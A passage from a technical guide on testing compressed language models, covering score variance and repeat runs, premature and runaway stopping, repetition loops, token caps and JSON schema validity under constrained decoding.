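A tester with time for 1,000 outputs can use 1,000 prompts once or 200 prompts five times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's changing answers. If a model passes prompt *i* with probability *pᵢ*, then for *n* prompts with *k* runs each:

variance of the score = (*B* + *W* / *k*) / *n*

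*B* is the variance of *pᵢ* across prompts, and *W* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), the variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs per prompt shrink only the *W* part, while more prompts shrink both.

Suppose the original passes 70% of prompts, with *B* = 0.15 and *W* = 0.06. To compare it with a similar compressed model, the tester takes the difference between the two pass probabilities on each prompt. Say that the variance of these differences is only 0.01, because the same prompts are hard for both models. The two models' run-to-run variances add up to 0.12. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

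| Prompts × runs | Outputs per model | One model's score | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 200 × 50 | 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Extra runs barely improve the estimate of a single model's score, and even fifty runs of 200 prompts are less precise than one run of 1,000. They help more when measuring the difference between two similar models, where five runs of 200 prompts are almost as good as one run of 1,000. Wang found that they often help such comparisons, because when two models answer the same questions, the noise from answers changing between runs is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the tester treats single runs as separate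 samples. Pairing the questions and averaging over runs cuts this to between 2 and 4 points.

For a fixed number of outputs, adding new prompts always gives a smaller error than repeating runs on the same prompts. More runs make sense when no more suitable prompts exist, or when the tester wants to know how repeatable the model is. The spread between runs also doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of questions. Ten runs of AIME 2024 show how well a model does on those 30 problems, but its score on another 30 could be quite different.

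### Resampling by prompt

If a tester treats 200 prompts with five runs each as 1,000 independent results, the standard error of one model's score comes out as 1.4 points when it is really 2.8. Many chance differences would then look significant. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts avoids this:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
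2. For every prompt drawn, take all the outputs of both models.
3. Calculate the difference between the two models' scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

If 300 prompts come from ten templates, and variants of the same template tend to pass or fail together, the tester should also draw whole templates rather than individual prompts. In the extreme case where all variants of a template behave alike, 300 clean outputs amount to ten independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%.

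To measure how much scores vary with the training seed, the team has to train several models with different seeds and compare them. Resampling prompts cannot show this variation.

### Repeatability as a requirement of its own

A compressed model can keep its average score and become less predictable. One way to detect this is to count the prompts that a model passes in all *k* runs. Here are two invented models that both pass 80% of the time:

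| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts it always passes | 76% | 60% |
| Prompts it passes half the time | 8% | 40% |
| Prompts it never passes | 16% | 0% |
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Passed in all five runs | 76.25% | 61.25% |
| Passed in at least one of five runs | 83.75% | 98.75% |
| Two runs disagree | 4% | 20% |

The compressed model is harder to rely on and debug in a program that acts on the first answer. It might work better in a program that can check an answer and retry, because no prompt makes it fail every time. The requirement, like the tolerance, therefore depends on the product.

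Real agents can complete a task in one run and fail it in another. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks were completed at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them were completed every time. The study did not test compressed models.

The tester has to choose *k* before the runs start, because the share of prompts passed in all *k* runs can only fall as *k* grows. Each prompt then gives one yes or no per model, so the McNemar test and the non-inferiority limit work as they do for a single run. If the tester runs a prompt *m* times, where *m* is greater than *k*, and *c* of those runs pass, the chance that *k* runs picked at random from them all passed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*). Averaging this chance over the prompts uses all *m* runs.

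A more direct measure of instability is *W*, the run-to-run variance from the formula above. For a prompt that passes *c* of *k* runs, the estimate is

*c*(*k* − *c*) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

The tester averages it over the prompts for each model and resamples by prompt to get an interval for the difference between the models. The expected disagreement between two runs is twice *W*. In the example, *W* is 0.02 for the original model and 0.10 for the compressed one, which gives the 4% and 20% in the last row.

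Three runs per prompt can be enough if there are hundreds of prompts, because the average covers all of them. But three training runs per method can be too few to compare how much the methods vary. In the *AQLoRA* study, one method seemed to have 71 times the variance of the other after three runs each (*p* = 0.03). The ratio fell to 1.9 after a fourth run of each, and after six runs it was 1.2.

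For agents, the tester must also decide which aspects of behaviour to compare across runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency in success, in the path taken and in the resources used. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tool-calling tasks at temperature 1.0. To compare the order of tool calls in two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, "search, email" and "search, search, email" differ by one edit, and the longer sequence has three steps, so the score is 0.67. The average score was 0.87. The overlap between the arguments, measured step by step, was lower, at 0.69, and the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

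In these tasks, 90.2% of runs were correct where the order of tool calls was consistent, against 61.2% where it wasn't. The consistency of the tool-call arguments had no significant link with correctness. A test that requires identical text would therefore raise many false alarms, and one that compares the order of tool calls is more useful. Yagubyan did not compare any compressed model with its original.

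Consistent behaviour across runs is of little use if the model is wrong each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models behaved consistently on 61 pairs of a model and a hard question, but the scorer marked 52 of those pairs wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers worded differently, but most were real errors.

### Evidence that compression makes models less repeatable

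There is good reason to expect quantized models to vary more across seeds and repeated runs. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites work by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who found that quantization shrinks the margins between a model's options. Narrower margins leave more decisions close to a tie, where a different seed or batch can change them. However, few studies have measured the effect directly, and their results are mixed.

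*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) provides the clearest test, with three sampled runs of each model on 562 harmful requests. Each reply began with a few prewritten words of compliance, and a judge model classified whether the rest fulfilled the request. For Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit quantization raised the run-to-run variance from 0.075 to 0.103 (95% interval for the increase, 0.013 to 0.043). At those variances, two runs of the 4-bit model would disagree on about 21% of prompts, compared with 15% for the original. For Llama-3.2-3B, the variance rose only from 0.091 to 0.101, which could be chance.

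Part of the increase in Qwen's variance may come from its higher compliance rate. Under greedy decoding, the 4-bit model complied with 24% of the requests and the original with 18%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is one half, so a rate that moves towards one half tends to raise the variance by itself. When both the average and the variance change, a tester can't attribute the change in variance to lost repeatability alone.

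The results for restarts were similar. The 4-bit versions of both Cloudflare models changed more decisions after a restart than their originals did, but the pair of starts that differed on only 4 decisions matched the larger original. The researchers did not restart any 4-bit version on llama.cpp.

Quantization also seems to make agents more sensitive to prefix reuse. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Patodiya) found that reuse changed 37.4% of an agent's episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with a 4-bit format. Every run repeated exactly when reuse was off, so the extra variation depended on how the server handled its cache.

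None of these experiments covers pruning, low-rank factorization or distillation. A team can measure how much its own compressed model varies using the repeat runs it already needs to estimate the noise floor, if it runs the compressed model as many times as the original.

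## Testing when the model stops

Because the end token can win at any step, a long reply has thousands of chances to stop too early, and once the task is done, it may miss its proper end and run on. If a wrong end token has the same probability *p* at every step, the chance of a premature stop within *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of a wrong end token per step | Within 100 tokens | Within 1,000 tokens | Within 10,000 tokens |
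|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0005 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

The second row differs from the first by only 0.0004 in probability at each step, yet four times as many 1,000-token replies would stop too early. With an average total variation that small over a text, the compressed model would look like an almost perfect copy of the original.

Ordinary rounding will rarely do this much damage. Multiplying a small probability by five requires the end token's logit to rise by about 1.6, but the logit in the four-weight example changed by only 0.14. A rise of 0.14 would increase the 9.5% risk to 10.9%. The probability also varies within a reply, because the end token has a meaningful chance of being chosen mainly where a sentence or paragraph ends. The total risk can still be the same. If a reply has twenty such places, a 0.5% chance of stopping at each gives a 9.5% risk overall,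 and a 2.5% chance gives 40%.

Stopping tests should use the production sampling settings. Greedy decoding never picks a stop token with a probability of 2.5%, so a greedy test can miss premature stops that users will see. Top-p sampling often removes such a token too, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out that discarding unlikely tokens can also discard the one that would have ended a loop.

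### What to log

The finish reason alone can't separate a good ending from a bad one, so the tester needs several facts about each output:

| What to log | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Finish reason | Whether the end token, a stop string or the cap ended the output |
| Length in tokens, with reasoning and answer counted separately | Growth in cost, and answers that shrink |
| Whether the reasoning section closed | Outputs that never got as far as an answer |
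| Repetition at the end of the output | Loops |
| Position of the first complete answer | Text that continues after the work is done |
| Whether the task was complete at the end token | Premature stops |

The tester can use the first column to calculate the share of outputs that hit the cap. For an agent, it makes sense to count whole tasks instead of single calls, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) does. One call that hits a limit can ruin a task in which every other call ended properly.

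Completeness takes the most work to test because what counts as complete depends on the task. A program can check that a report has all its sections or that a table has a row for every customer. For free text, a person or a model has to judge whether the reply breaks off.

Repetition looks easier to measure, but definitions differ. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a score based on *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens:

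repetition = 1 − *D*₂ × *D*₃ × *D*₄

*D*ₙ is the number of distinct *n*-grams divided by the total number. If "wait let me check" is written three times and each word counts as a token, there are 4 distinct pairs out of 11, 4 distinct triples out of 10 and 4 distinct runs of four out of 9, so the score is 0.94. Twelve different words would score 0.

Scores like this also rise for harmless text, such as JSON that repeats its field names. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, count outputs in which an 8-gram occurs at least three times. Averaged over four maths and coding benchmarks, 30.2% of the original GLM-4.7-Flash's outputs met this criterion. Removing 19% of its layers raised the figure to 41.5%, but removing half of its experts lowered it to 16.9%. They applied the measure only to outputs that ended normally, so it excludes any loop that ran to the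 cap.

It's better to look for loops at the end of the output. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) takes the last 64 characters, finds their nearest earlier occurrence and treats the distance between the two as a possible loop length. If the text keeps repeating at that distance, the output is in a loop.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) defines the commit gap as the share of the reasoning that comes after the first answer a program can read. If that answer appears at token 2,000 of 10,000, the gap is 80%. Some checking after a first answer is useful, so a compressed model's gap means little unless it is compared with the original model's.

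### Telling the failures apart

These facts are enough to sort most bad endings:

| Finish reason | What the output looks like | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural end | A required part is missing | Premature stop |
| Usually the cap | The last lines repeat | Repetition loop |
| Natural end or cap | A complete answer appeared long before, and the text after it keeps changing | Needless further reasoning |
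| Cap | No complete answer and no repetition | Probably cut off by the cap |

Alimaskina and colleagues also classified loops by whether the model had already given an answer. Looping before an answer suggests that the model couldn't find a solution, and looping after one that it had a solution but failed to stop. The distinction matters for repairs, because their loop detector either takes the earlier answer or hands the problem to the original 16-bit model. This raised a 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, though some of the gain came from problems the 16-bit model solved.

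Rerunning the capped outputs with a higher cap tests the last row. When Song and Zheng doubled the cap from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens for a Qwen3.6 model with 30% of its experts removed, its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose by 7.7 points, so the old cap had cut off useful work. The accuracy of a version with 30% of its layers removed stayed near 0.37%.

### Reasoning models that find the answer and carry on

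Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, give the most detailed account of late stopping after quantization. They tested QwQ-32B and four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. They quantized the weights to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and with AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most to each layer's output. They also used FlatQuant to quantize the weights, activations and attention cache, either all to 4 bits or all to 8. They ran the models on five maths, coding and science benchmarks at a temperature of 0.6.

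These are the accuracies and average reasoning lengths on MATH-500 with AWQ:

| Model | Original | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 85.6%, 5,156 tokens | 83.0%, 6,321 tokens | 47.0%, 23,444 tokens |
| Qwen 7B | 93.2%, 3,937 tokens | 93.4%, 3,977 tokens | 91.2%, 4,842 tokens |
| Llama 8B | 89.0%, 4,629 tokens | 89.2%, 4,763 tokens | 80.4%, 5,357 tokens |
| Qwen 14B | 94.6%, 3,735 tokens | 95.0%, 3,626 tokens | 93.0%, 4,277 tokens |
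| QwQ-32B | 97.2%, 4,494 tokens | 97.4%, 4,486 tokens | 96.0%, 4,612 tokens |

At 3 bits, the smallest model wrote 4.5 times as much as its original and got far fewer answers right. None of the others' output grew nearly as much. At 4 bits, the four larger models wrote about as much as their originals, while the smallest wrote 23% more. On GSM8K, the 4-bit versions of the smallest model wrote 40% and 49% more than the original but lost at most 1.8 points of accuracy.

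Lotfi and colleagues sorted the smallest model's wrong answers on MATH-500 into four types. They labelled some by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched theirs more than 95% of the time, and then used it to label the rest. They call an error overthinking if the model reached the right solution in its reasoning but didn't give it as the final answer. The other types are logical errors, arithmetic errors, and a mixed group that includes bad formatting.

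| Version | Wrong answers out of 500 | Overthinking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, all 4-bit | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 265 | 139 | 52% |

In the AWQ version, 52% of the failures were problems the model had already solved, but that figure is for the worst method on the weakest model. Other kinds of error also more than doubled in that version, from 53 to 126. With GPTQ, overthinking made up almost the same share of errors as in the original. Lotfi and colleagues' conclusion that quantized reasoning models fail because they can't stop thinking is therefore too strong.

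Their explanation is convincing. They ran the original and the 3-bit AWQ version over identical text and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was largest where the original was already uncertain about the next token (a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability). Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" are two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at these positions as elsewhere, so a small error there can start a new line of reasoning. Digits and mathematical symbols hardly changed.

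To reduce overthinking, Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the logits of 50 hesitation words at every step. For the smallest model, this shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% on average, depending on the size of the penalty. In the 3-bit AWQ version, the best penalty cut overthinking errors on MATH-500 from 139 to 58 and raised accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2%. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect, and making the hesitation words more likely lengthened the reasoning by up to 445%, so these words affect length.

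The accuracy gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried eight penalties on the same questions and reported the best score. The penalty also shortened the original models' reasoning by 6 to 10%. A team that ships a penalty with its compressed model should run all its tests with the penalty on and also try the penalty on the original model.

### A distilled model that runs out of room

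In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed much further. They stored half of the weight groups of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model at 4 bits per weight and limited the weights in the other half to three possible values (1.58 bits), for an average of 2.79 bits per weight. After plain rounding to this precision, the model solved no problems on any benchmark that required written output. They then trained the quantized model to match a full-precision teacher on a fixed collection of texts.

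By one measure this worked well. On nine question-answering benchmarks scored by likelihood, the compressed model averaged 43.4% and the original 46.1%. The researchers also had both models write out answers to 200 problems from each of two maths benchmarks, using greedy decoding:

| | Original | After distillation | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, used up the token budget | 27% | 95% | 53% |
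| MATH-500, ended in repeated 8-grams | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| GSM8K, used up the token budget | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| GSM8K, ended in repeated 8-grams | 2% | 30% | 2% |

After distillation, 95% of the MATH-500 outputs reached the token limit. At least a quarter of all outputs reached it without ending in a repetition, so a loop detector alone would have missed them.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the share of outputs still running after each number of tokens. The two models' curves were similar for the first few dozen tokens and then separated, so a test with one-sentence answers could have missed the difference. Their explanation is that the student had learned to continue text like the teacher's, so when it continues its own text, each unusual token takes it further from anything in its training data.

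In the last column, the compressed model wrote its own solutions during training, while a teacher scored every token and a program rewarded correct results. This removed most of the loops and raised accuracy on the full MATH-500 from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. But 53% of the outputs still hit the token limit, almost twice the original's share. A team that looked only at the three-point loss in accuracy would miss how often the model doesn't finish.

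### Whether the model still recognises the end

A compressed model might keep generating text for too long because it no longer assigns a high probability to stopping, or because it never reaches a point where stopping makes sense. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes for pruned reasoning models in *To Reason but Not to Stop*. They gave the pruned models correct solutions written by the original model. They then recorded the probability that the pruned models assigned to the token that closes the reasoning section, at the point where the original model had stopped reasoning.

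For the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen on MATH-500, this probability was 0.996 with 50% of the weights removed, 0.924 with 60% removed and 0.040 with 70% removed. So with 60% removed, the model still detected the end of a solution it had not written, but when it wrote its own, it failed to finish on 16.8% of the problems that the original had solved, up from 3.8% with 50% removed. The share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

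With 60% of the model's weights removed, 41.4% of the unfinished outputs already contained the answer, typically 13% of the way through. On AIME 2025, raising the output limit from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens cut unfinished outputs from 42.5% to 12.5% for the model with half its weights removed, but accuracy hardly changed.

Some of the damage may be confined to a small part of the model. *RTAQ* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models at about 2 bits and found that roughly 2% of the experts specialise in ending the reasoning. In one model, 83% of these experts were active just before the reasoning ended, compared with 5 to 7% during ordinary reasoning. Methods for choosing which experts get more bits usually average over all tokens, so they give little weight to experts that matter at one token in thousands. Keeping this group at 3 bits shortened the average output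 on a coding benchmark from 43,100 tokens to 37,500.

However, low precision doesn't always cause loops. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports no additional loops on 120 problems when precision dropped from 4 bits to 2. When the researchers also removed three-quarters of the experts, 44 of the 120 replies hit the limit, all of them looping. A team that combines two kinds of compression should test each separately before blaming either.

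### Few measurements of premature stops

Few studies have directly measured premature stops after compression; Song and Zheng come closest. When they raised the share of layers removed from their Qwen3.6 model from 30% to 60%, its average output on AIME fell from 7,806 tokens to 1,564, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 512 attempts fell from 5.6% to zero. The heavily pruned model usually stopped by itself, with a wrong answer or no answer.

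Another of their results is more worrying because it involves 14 coding problems that the original model had solved in every attempt. After they narrowed the model's layers by 30%, only 30% of attempts succeeded. Just 2% hit the cap, so at least 68% ended normally but were wrong. The study doesn't separate programs that broke off from complete programs with a bug, so the number of premature stops is unknown.

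*BitCal-TTS* (2026) reports a "premature-stop rate" for quantized models, as high as 63% for one with 3 billion weights. In those tests, an outside program stopped the reasoning when an answer seemed ready, so the rate doesn't measure when the model produces its own end token. Answering before making a necessary tool call is a different fault and belongs with the schema tests.

Since so little is known, testers need their own measurement. They can adapt the method of Nguyen and colleagues by having the compressed model read the original's complete replies and recording the end token's probability *pₜ* at every position before the end. For sampling at temperature 1, the chance that the compressed model would have stopped early on that text is

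1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

If production uses top-p, the tester should apply it to the probabilities first. Checking the probabilities can reveal a risk of one in ten thousand without generating ten thousand replies. It can't replace testing full outputs, because a model can do well on the original model's text and badly on text it generates itself, as the pruned models showed.

### How a low cap hides late stopping

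If a token cap cuts off both the original model and the compressed one, their outputs look equally long. In *GHOST-Q*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) had three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, describe 1,004 images at each of three levels of precision. With a cap of 256 tokens, 88% of the 9,036 descriptions were incomplete. For one of the models, Idefics3, at least 99.7% were incomplete at every precision, so the test could hardly have detected whether compression made its outputs longer. When the researchers raised the cap to 1,024 tokens for 90 descriptions by the original models, the longest had 769 tokens.

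The other two models hit the cap less often after 4-bit quantization, with InternVL3's share falling from 91.6% to 84.1%. Quantization can evidently shorten outputs too, but the study doesn't show whether the shorter descriptions left anything out.

Here is an invented example of how the cap affects average reply length. Both models end 90 of 100 replies after 400 tokens. The original model ends the other ten after 600 tokens, and the compressed model never ends them.

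| Cap | Original: average, share capped | Compressed: average, share capped |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 410 tokens, 10% | 410 tokens, 10% |
| 8,000 | 420 tokens, 0% | 1,160 tokens, 10% |
| 32,000 | 420 tokens, 0% | 3,560 tokens, 10% |

At a cap of 500, the models look identical. At higher caps, the compressed model's average reply length depends mostly on the cap. Leaving out the capped replies would be worse, because the compressed model's average would then be 400 and it would seem more concise than the original.

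If a reply is cut off at 8,000 tokens, its natural length is known only to be at least 8,000. Statisticians call such lengths censored, and an average that includes them is a lower limit. In Yao, Xu and colleagues' *STEPQuant* (2026), a Kimi model with 4-bit recurrent state (a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token) solved none of the AIME problems and averaged 63,400 tokens under a cap of 65,536. Most of its outputs had probably hit the cap, so their natural lengths are unknown.

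The curve that Chen and colleagues plotted avoids this problem. If every output has the same cap, testers can directly count the share still running after *t* tokens for any *t* below the cap. The cap also doesn't affect the median as long as fewer than half of the outputs reach it. Testers should report the curve, the median and the share of outputs capped.

If outputs have different limits, for example because some requests timed out, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics can estimate the share still running at a given length. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs end within 1,000 tokens, and a timeout then cuts off 20 of the other 40. Of the 20 that continue, 10 end by token 2,000. The estimated share still running at that point is 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, whereas counting only the 10 outputs known to be still running would give 10%. The method assumes that the outputs that timed out would have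 behaved like those that continued. This assumption fails if looping outputs are more likely to time out, so it is better to give every output the same generous limit.

### Two complete tests

These two tests are for an invented product that writes reports and answers customers' questions:

| Part | Early stopping | Late stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | 1,000 requests for outputs of about 1,000 tokens, such as a report with ten named sections or a table with 40 rows, each based on a different document | 1,250 requests drawn at random from last month's traffic |
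| Decoding settings | Production sampling settings, with a cap of four times the original's longest output in a trial run | The same |
| Event counted | The output ends naturally with a required part missing | The output hits the cap, ends in a loop, or continues with unrelated text after a complete answer |
| Comparison | The original has to pass the same test | The original on the same requests |
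| Tolerance | A premature-stop rate below 1% | At most 1 percentage point more late stops, and outputs at most 10% longer |
| Blocking result | Five or more premature stops | A 95% upper limit of 1 point or more on the increase in late stops, or of 10% or more on the growth in length |

The early test uses an absolute limit because half a report is useless even if the original model also stops early. A model passes if it stops prematurely in four or fewer of 1,000 outputs. A model with a true rate of 1%, which is the limit, has only a 3% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 0.2% has a 95% chance. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, a 1% rate means about one wrong end token in 100,000 steps. The model in the first row of the opening table would stop prematurely in about 95 of the 1,000 outputs.

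The test for late stopping compares the compressed model with the original, since even good models sometimes stop late. If the two models are equally good and the result flips between them on 2% of requests, Singh's planning formula gives 1,237 requests for an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 1 percentage point. Loops may be rare in ordinary traffic, so it is worth adding a separate set of a few hundred requests for long lists and JSON. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of prose prompts and 16% of structured ones, while Qwen3-4B looped on no prose prompts and 21% of structured ones.

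The limit on length is meant to catch needless reasoning, which often ends normally before reaching the cap. For each request, the tester divides the length of the compressed model's output by the length of the original's and takes the logarithm of the ratio, so that a few enormous outputs don't dominate the average. The tester then averages the logarithms and exponentiates the result to get the typical growth, and resamples by prompt to get its upper confidence limit. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.8, this upper limit is about 4% above the estimate with 1,250 requests. Capped outputs count at the length of the cap, which understates the growth, but the limit on late stops covers them.

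The team can check that the test for late stopping is able to fail by setting a wrong end token on the server, an error found in some converted files. To check the test for early stopping, the team can add 1.6 to the end token's logit at every step, which makes small probabilities about five times as large.

Models that pass an accuracy test may well fail the length limit. In the study by Lotfi and colleagues, the 4-bit GPTQ version of the 7B model scored 92.6% on MATH-500, compared with 93.2% for the original, but used 16% more tokens.

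## Testing whether output fits its schema

A reply that stops in the right place can still fail to parse, break the schema or contain wrong values. Compression can cause any one of these faults without the others, so a tester should count them separately.

### Parsing, schema and values

Take the invented program that extracts orders from emails. A customer writes "Please send 12 desk lamps by express delivery", and the program expects an object that fits this schema:

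```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "product": {"type": "string"},
    "quantity": {"type": "integer"},
    "delivery": {"type": "string", "enum": ["standard", "express"]}
  },
  "required": ["product", "quantity", "delivery"]
}
```

| Output | Parses | Fits the schema | Values right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"product": "desk lamp", "quantity": 12,` | No | | |
| `{"product": "desk lamp", "quantity": "12", "delivery": "express"}` | Yes | No, the quantity is text | |
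| `{"product": "desk lamp", "quantity": 2, "delivery": "express"}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"product": "desk lamp", "quantity": 12, "delivery": "express"}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program detects the errors in the first two rows and can retry. It can't detect the error in the third row, so the customer gets two lamps.

Whether the quoted `"12"` counts as an error depends on the validator. Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, converts it to a number by default and accepts it, while a strict JSON Schema validator rejects it. The tester should use the same validator as the product.

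Wrong values are far more common than broken schemas, at least in large models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a text, a question and a schema. Output from the top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference and only 46.9% of its objects were entirely correct. The scoring is harsh, since "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", but much of the gap probably comes from real errors.

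Test schemas should be as large as the product's. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on extracting data from PDF files. With a schema of 369 fields, no model produced any valid output. With a sports results schema that had six levels of nesting but only 12 fields, 90% of outputs were valid, so the number of fields mattered more than the depth of nesting.

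### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents most schema errors while the model is writing. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar. Then, at every step:

1. The grammar's state records what may come next. After `"quantity": ` it allows only an integer.
2. The software works out which tokens in the vocabulary could continue a valid object from there.
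3. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. This is called masking.
4. The softmax then spreads the full probability over the allowed tokens. Each keeps its share relative to the others: *p*′(token) = *p*(token) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens).
5. The software picks a token as usual and updates the state. Once the object is complete, only the end token remains (and perhaps some whitespace).

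Here is step 3 for the quantity, with invented probabilities:

| Next token | Allowed | Original | Compressed | Compressed, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `12` | Yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `2` | Yes | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| `"` | No | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0 |
| `null` | No | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |

Without the mask, greedy decoding makes the compressed model open a quotation mark and break the schema. With the mask, it writes 12, as the original does. Under sampling at temperature 1, the masked compressed model orders two lamps 25% of the time and the masked original about 2% of the time, though every output from both fits the schema. The probability removed by the mask (0.60 for the compressed model, 0.08 for the original) is worth logging if the engine can report it, because it reveals the change even when the outputs are the same.

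### What the constraint can't guarantee

A finished output fits the grammar but may not fit the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) ran six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real-world schemas and found gaps in what they support. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026), Dong, Qian and colleagues had to validate every output afterwards because the grammar software ignored `maxItems`, the limit on the length of a list. JSON Schema can't express a rule such as "the total must equal the sum of the lines". Libraries can also differ in the whitespace they allow, so *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) warns that one schema may yield different outputs in different libraries.

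The token cap can also cut off constrained output before the object is complete. Dong and colleagues saw 27 failures in 84 trials with a 32-token cap because the JSON broke off partway, and none with a 64-token cap.

The constraint also affects whether the model can respond without filling in the schema. If it covers the whole reply, the model has to put something in the fields and can't ask a question or report that the email contains no order. A schema can allow for the missing order by including, for example, a `status` field that accepts `no_order`. If the constraint begins only when the model opens a tool call, the model can still reply in prose and never produce an object.

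The largest gap in a schema check is that it doesn't test whether the values are right. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small uncompressed models on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of their outputs fitted the schema without constrained decoding, and all of them did with it. Where a model had written a price as text, the constraint produced the right number. But one task needed both a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search call in every condition, because the schema accepted a list with one call. Another model made both calls when constrained, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

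The constraint can make values less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model for 200 calendar entries. All the outputs fitted the schema with or without the constraint, but 91.5% were right without it and only 48.0% with it. Of the 104 wrong entries under the constraint, 102 had only the duration wrong, such as a 30-minute meeting listed as 180 minutes. This suggests an odd interaction between the grammar and the way this model writes durations, rather than a general loss of ability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also found that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model, with a drop of 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. A compressed model may react differently from its original, but none of these studies tested that.

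### Measuring with the constraint off and on

The tester should therefore run both models twice, once with the constraint on, as users will get them, and once with it off, to see how far compression has changed the model's own formatting. Suppose the order program gives these counts for 1,000 emails:

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Off: fits the schema | 980 | 966 |
| Off: every value right | 951 | 937 |
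| On: fits the schema | 1,000 | 999 |
| On: every value right | 960 | 939 |

Turning the constraint on makes 33 more of the compressed model's outputs valid, but only two more orders are right. The number of wrong orders that fit the schema rises from 29 to 60, compared with 29 to 40 for the original model, and the program won't retry any of them. A team that checked only validity with the constraint on would see 999 against 1,000 and approve the compressed model.

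Validity with the constraint off can be very sensitive to the serving setup. Dong and colleagues had an uncompressed model write small decision trees in JSON. Adding two launch options that made the engine recompile its low-level routines cut the share of valid trees from 88.1% to 18.3%, with the same weights and prompts. The share recovered when they restored the old launch command. The whole difference came from whether the model wrote one field near the start, `"action": "WAIT"`. When two tokens are almost equally likely at a position that occurs in every output, the choice between them can determine the entire score, so the noise floor for schema tests should include variation across restarts with the exact production command.

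The schema itself may also cause failures. Dong and colleagues' schema originally allowed either one action or a list of actions. When they removed that choice, the unconstrained model produced valid output in all 60 tests, whereas the model constrained with the old schema did so in only 50. If both the original and the compressed model often fail, simplifying the schema is an easy first step.

### Comparisons across bit widths

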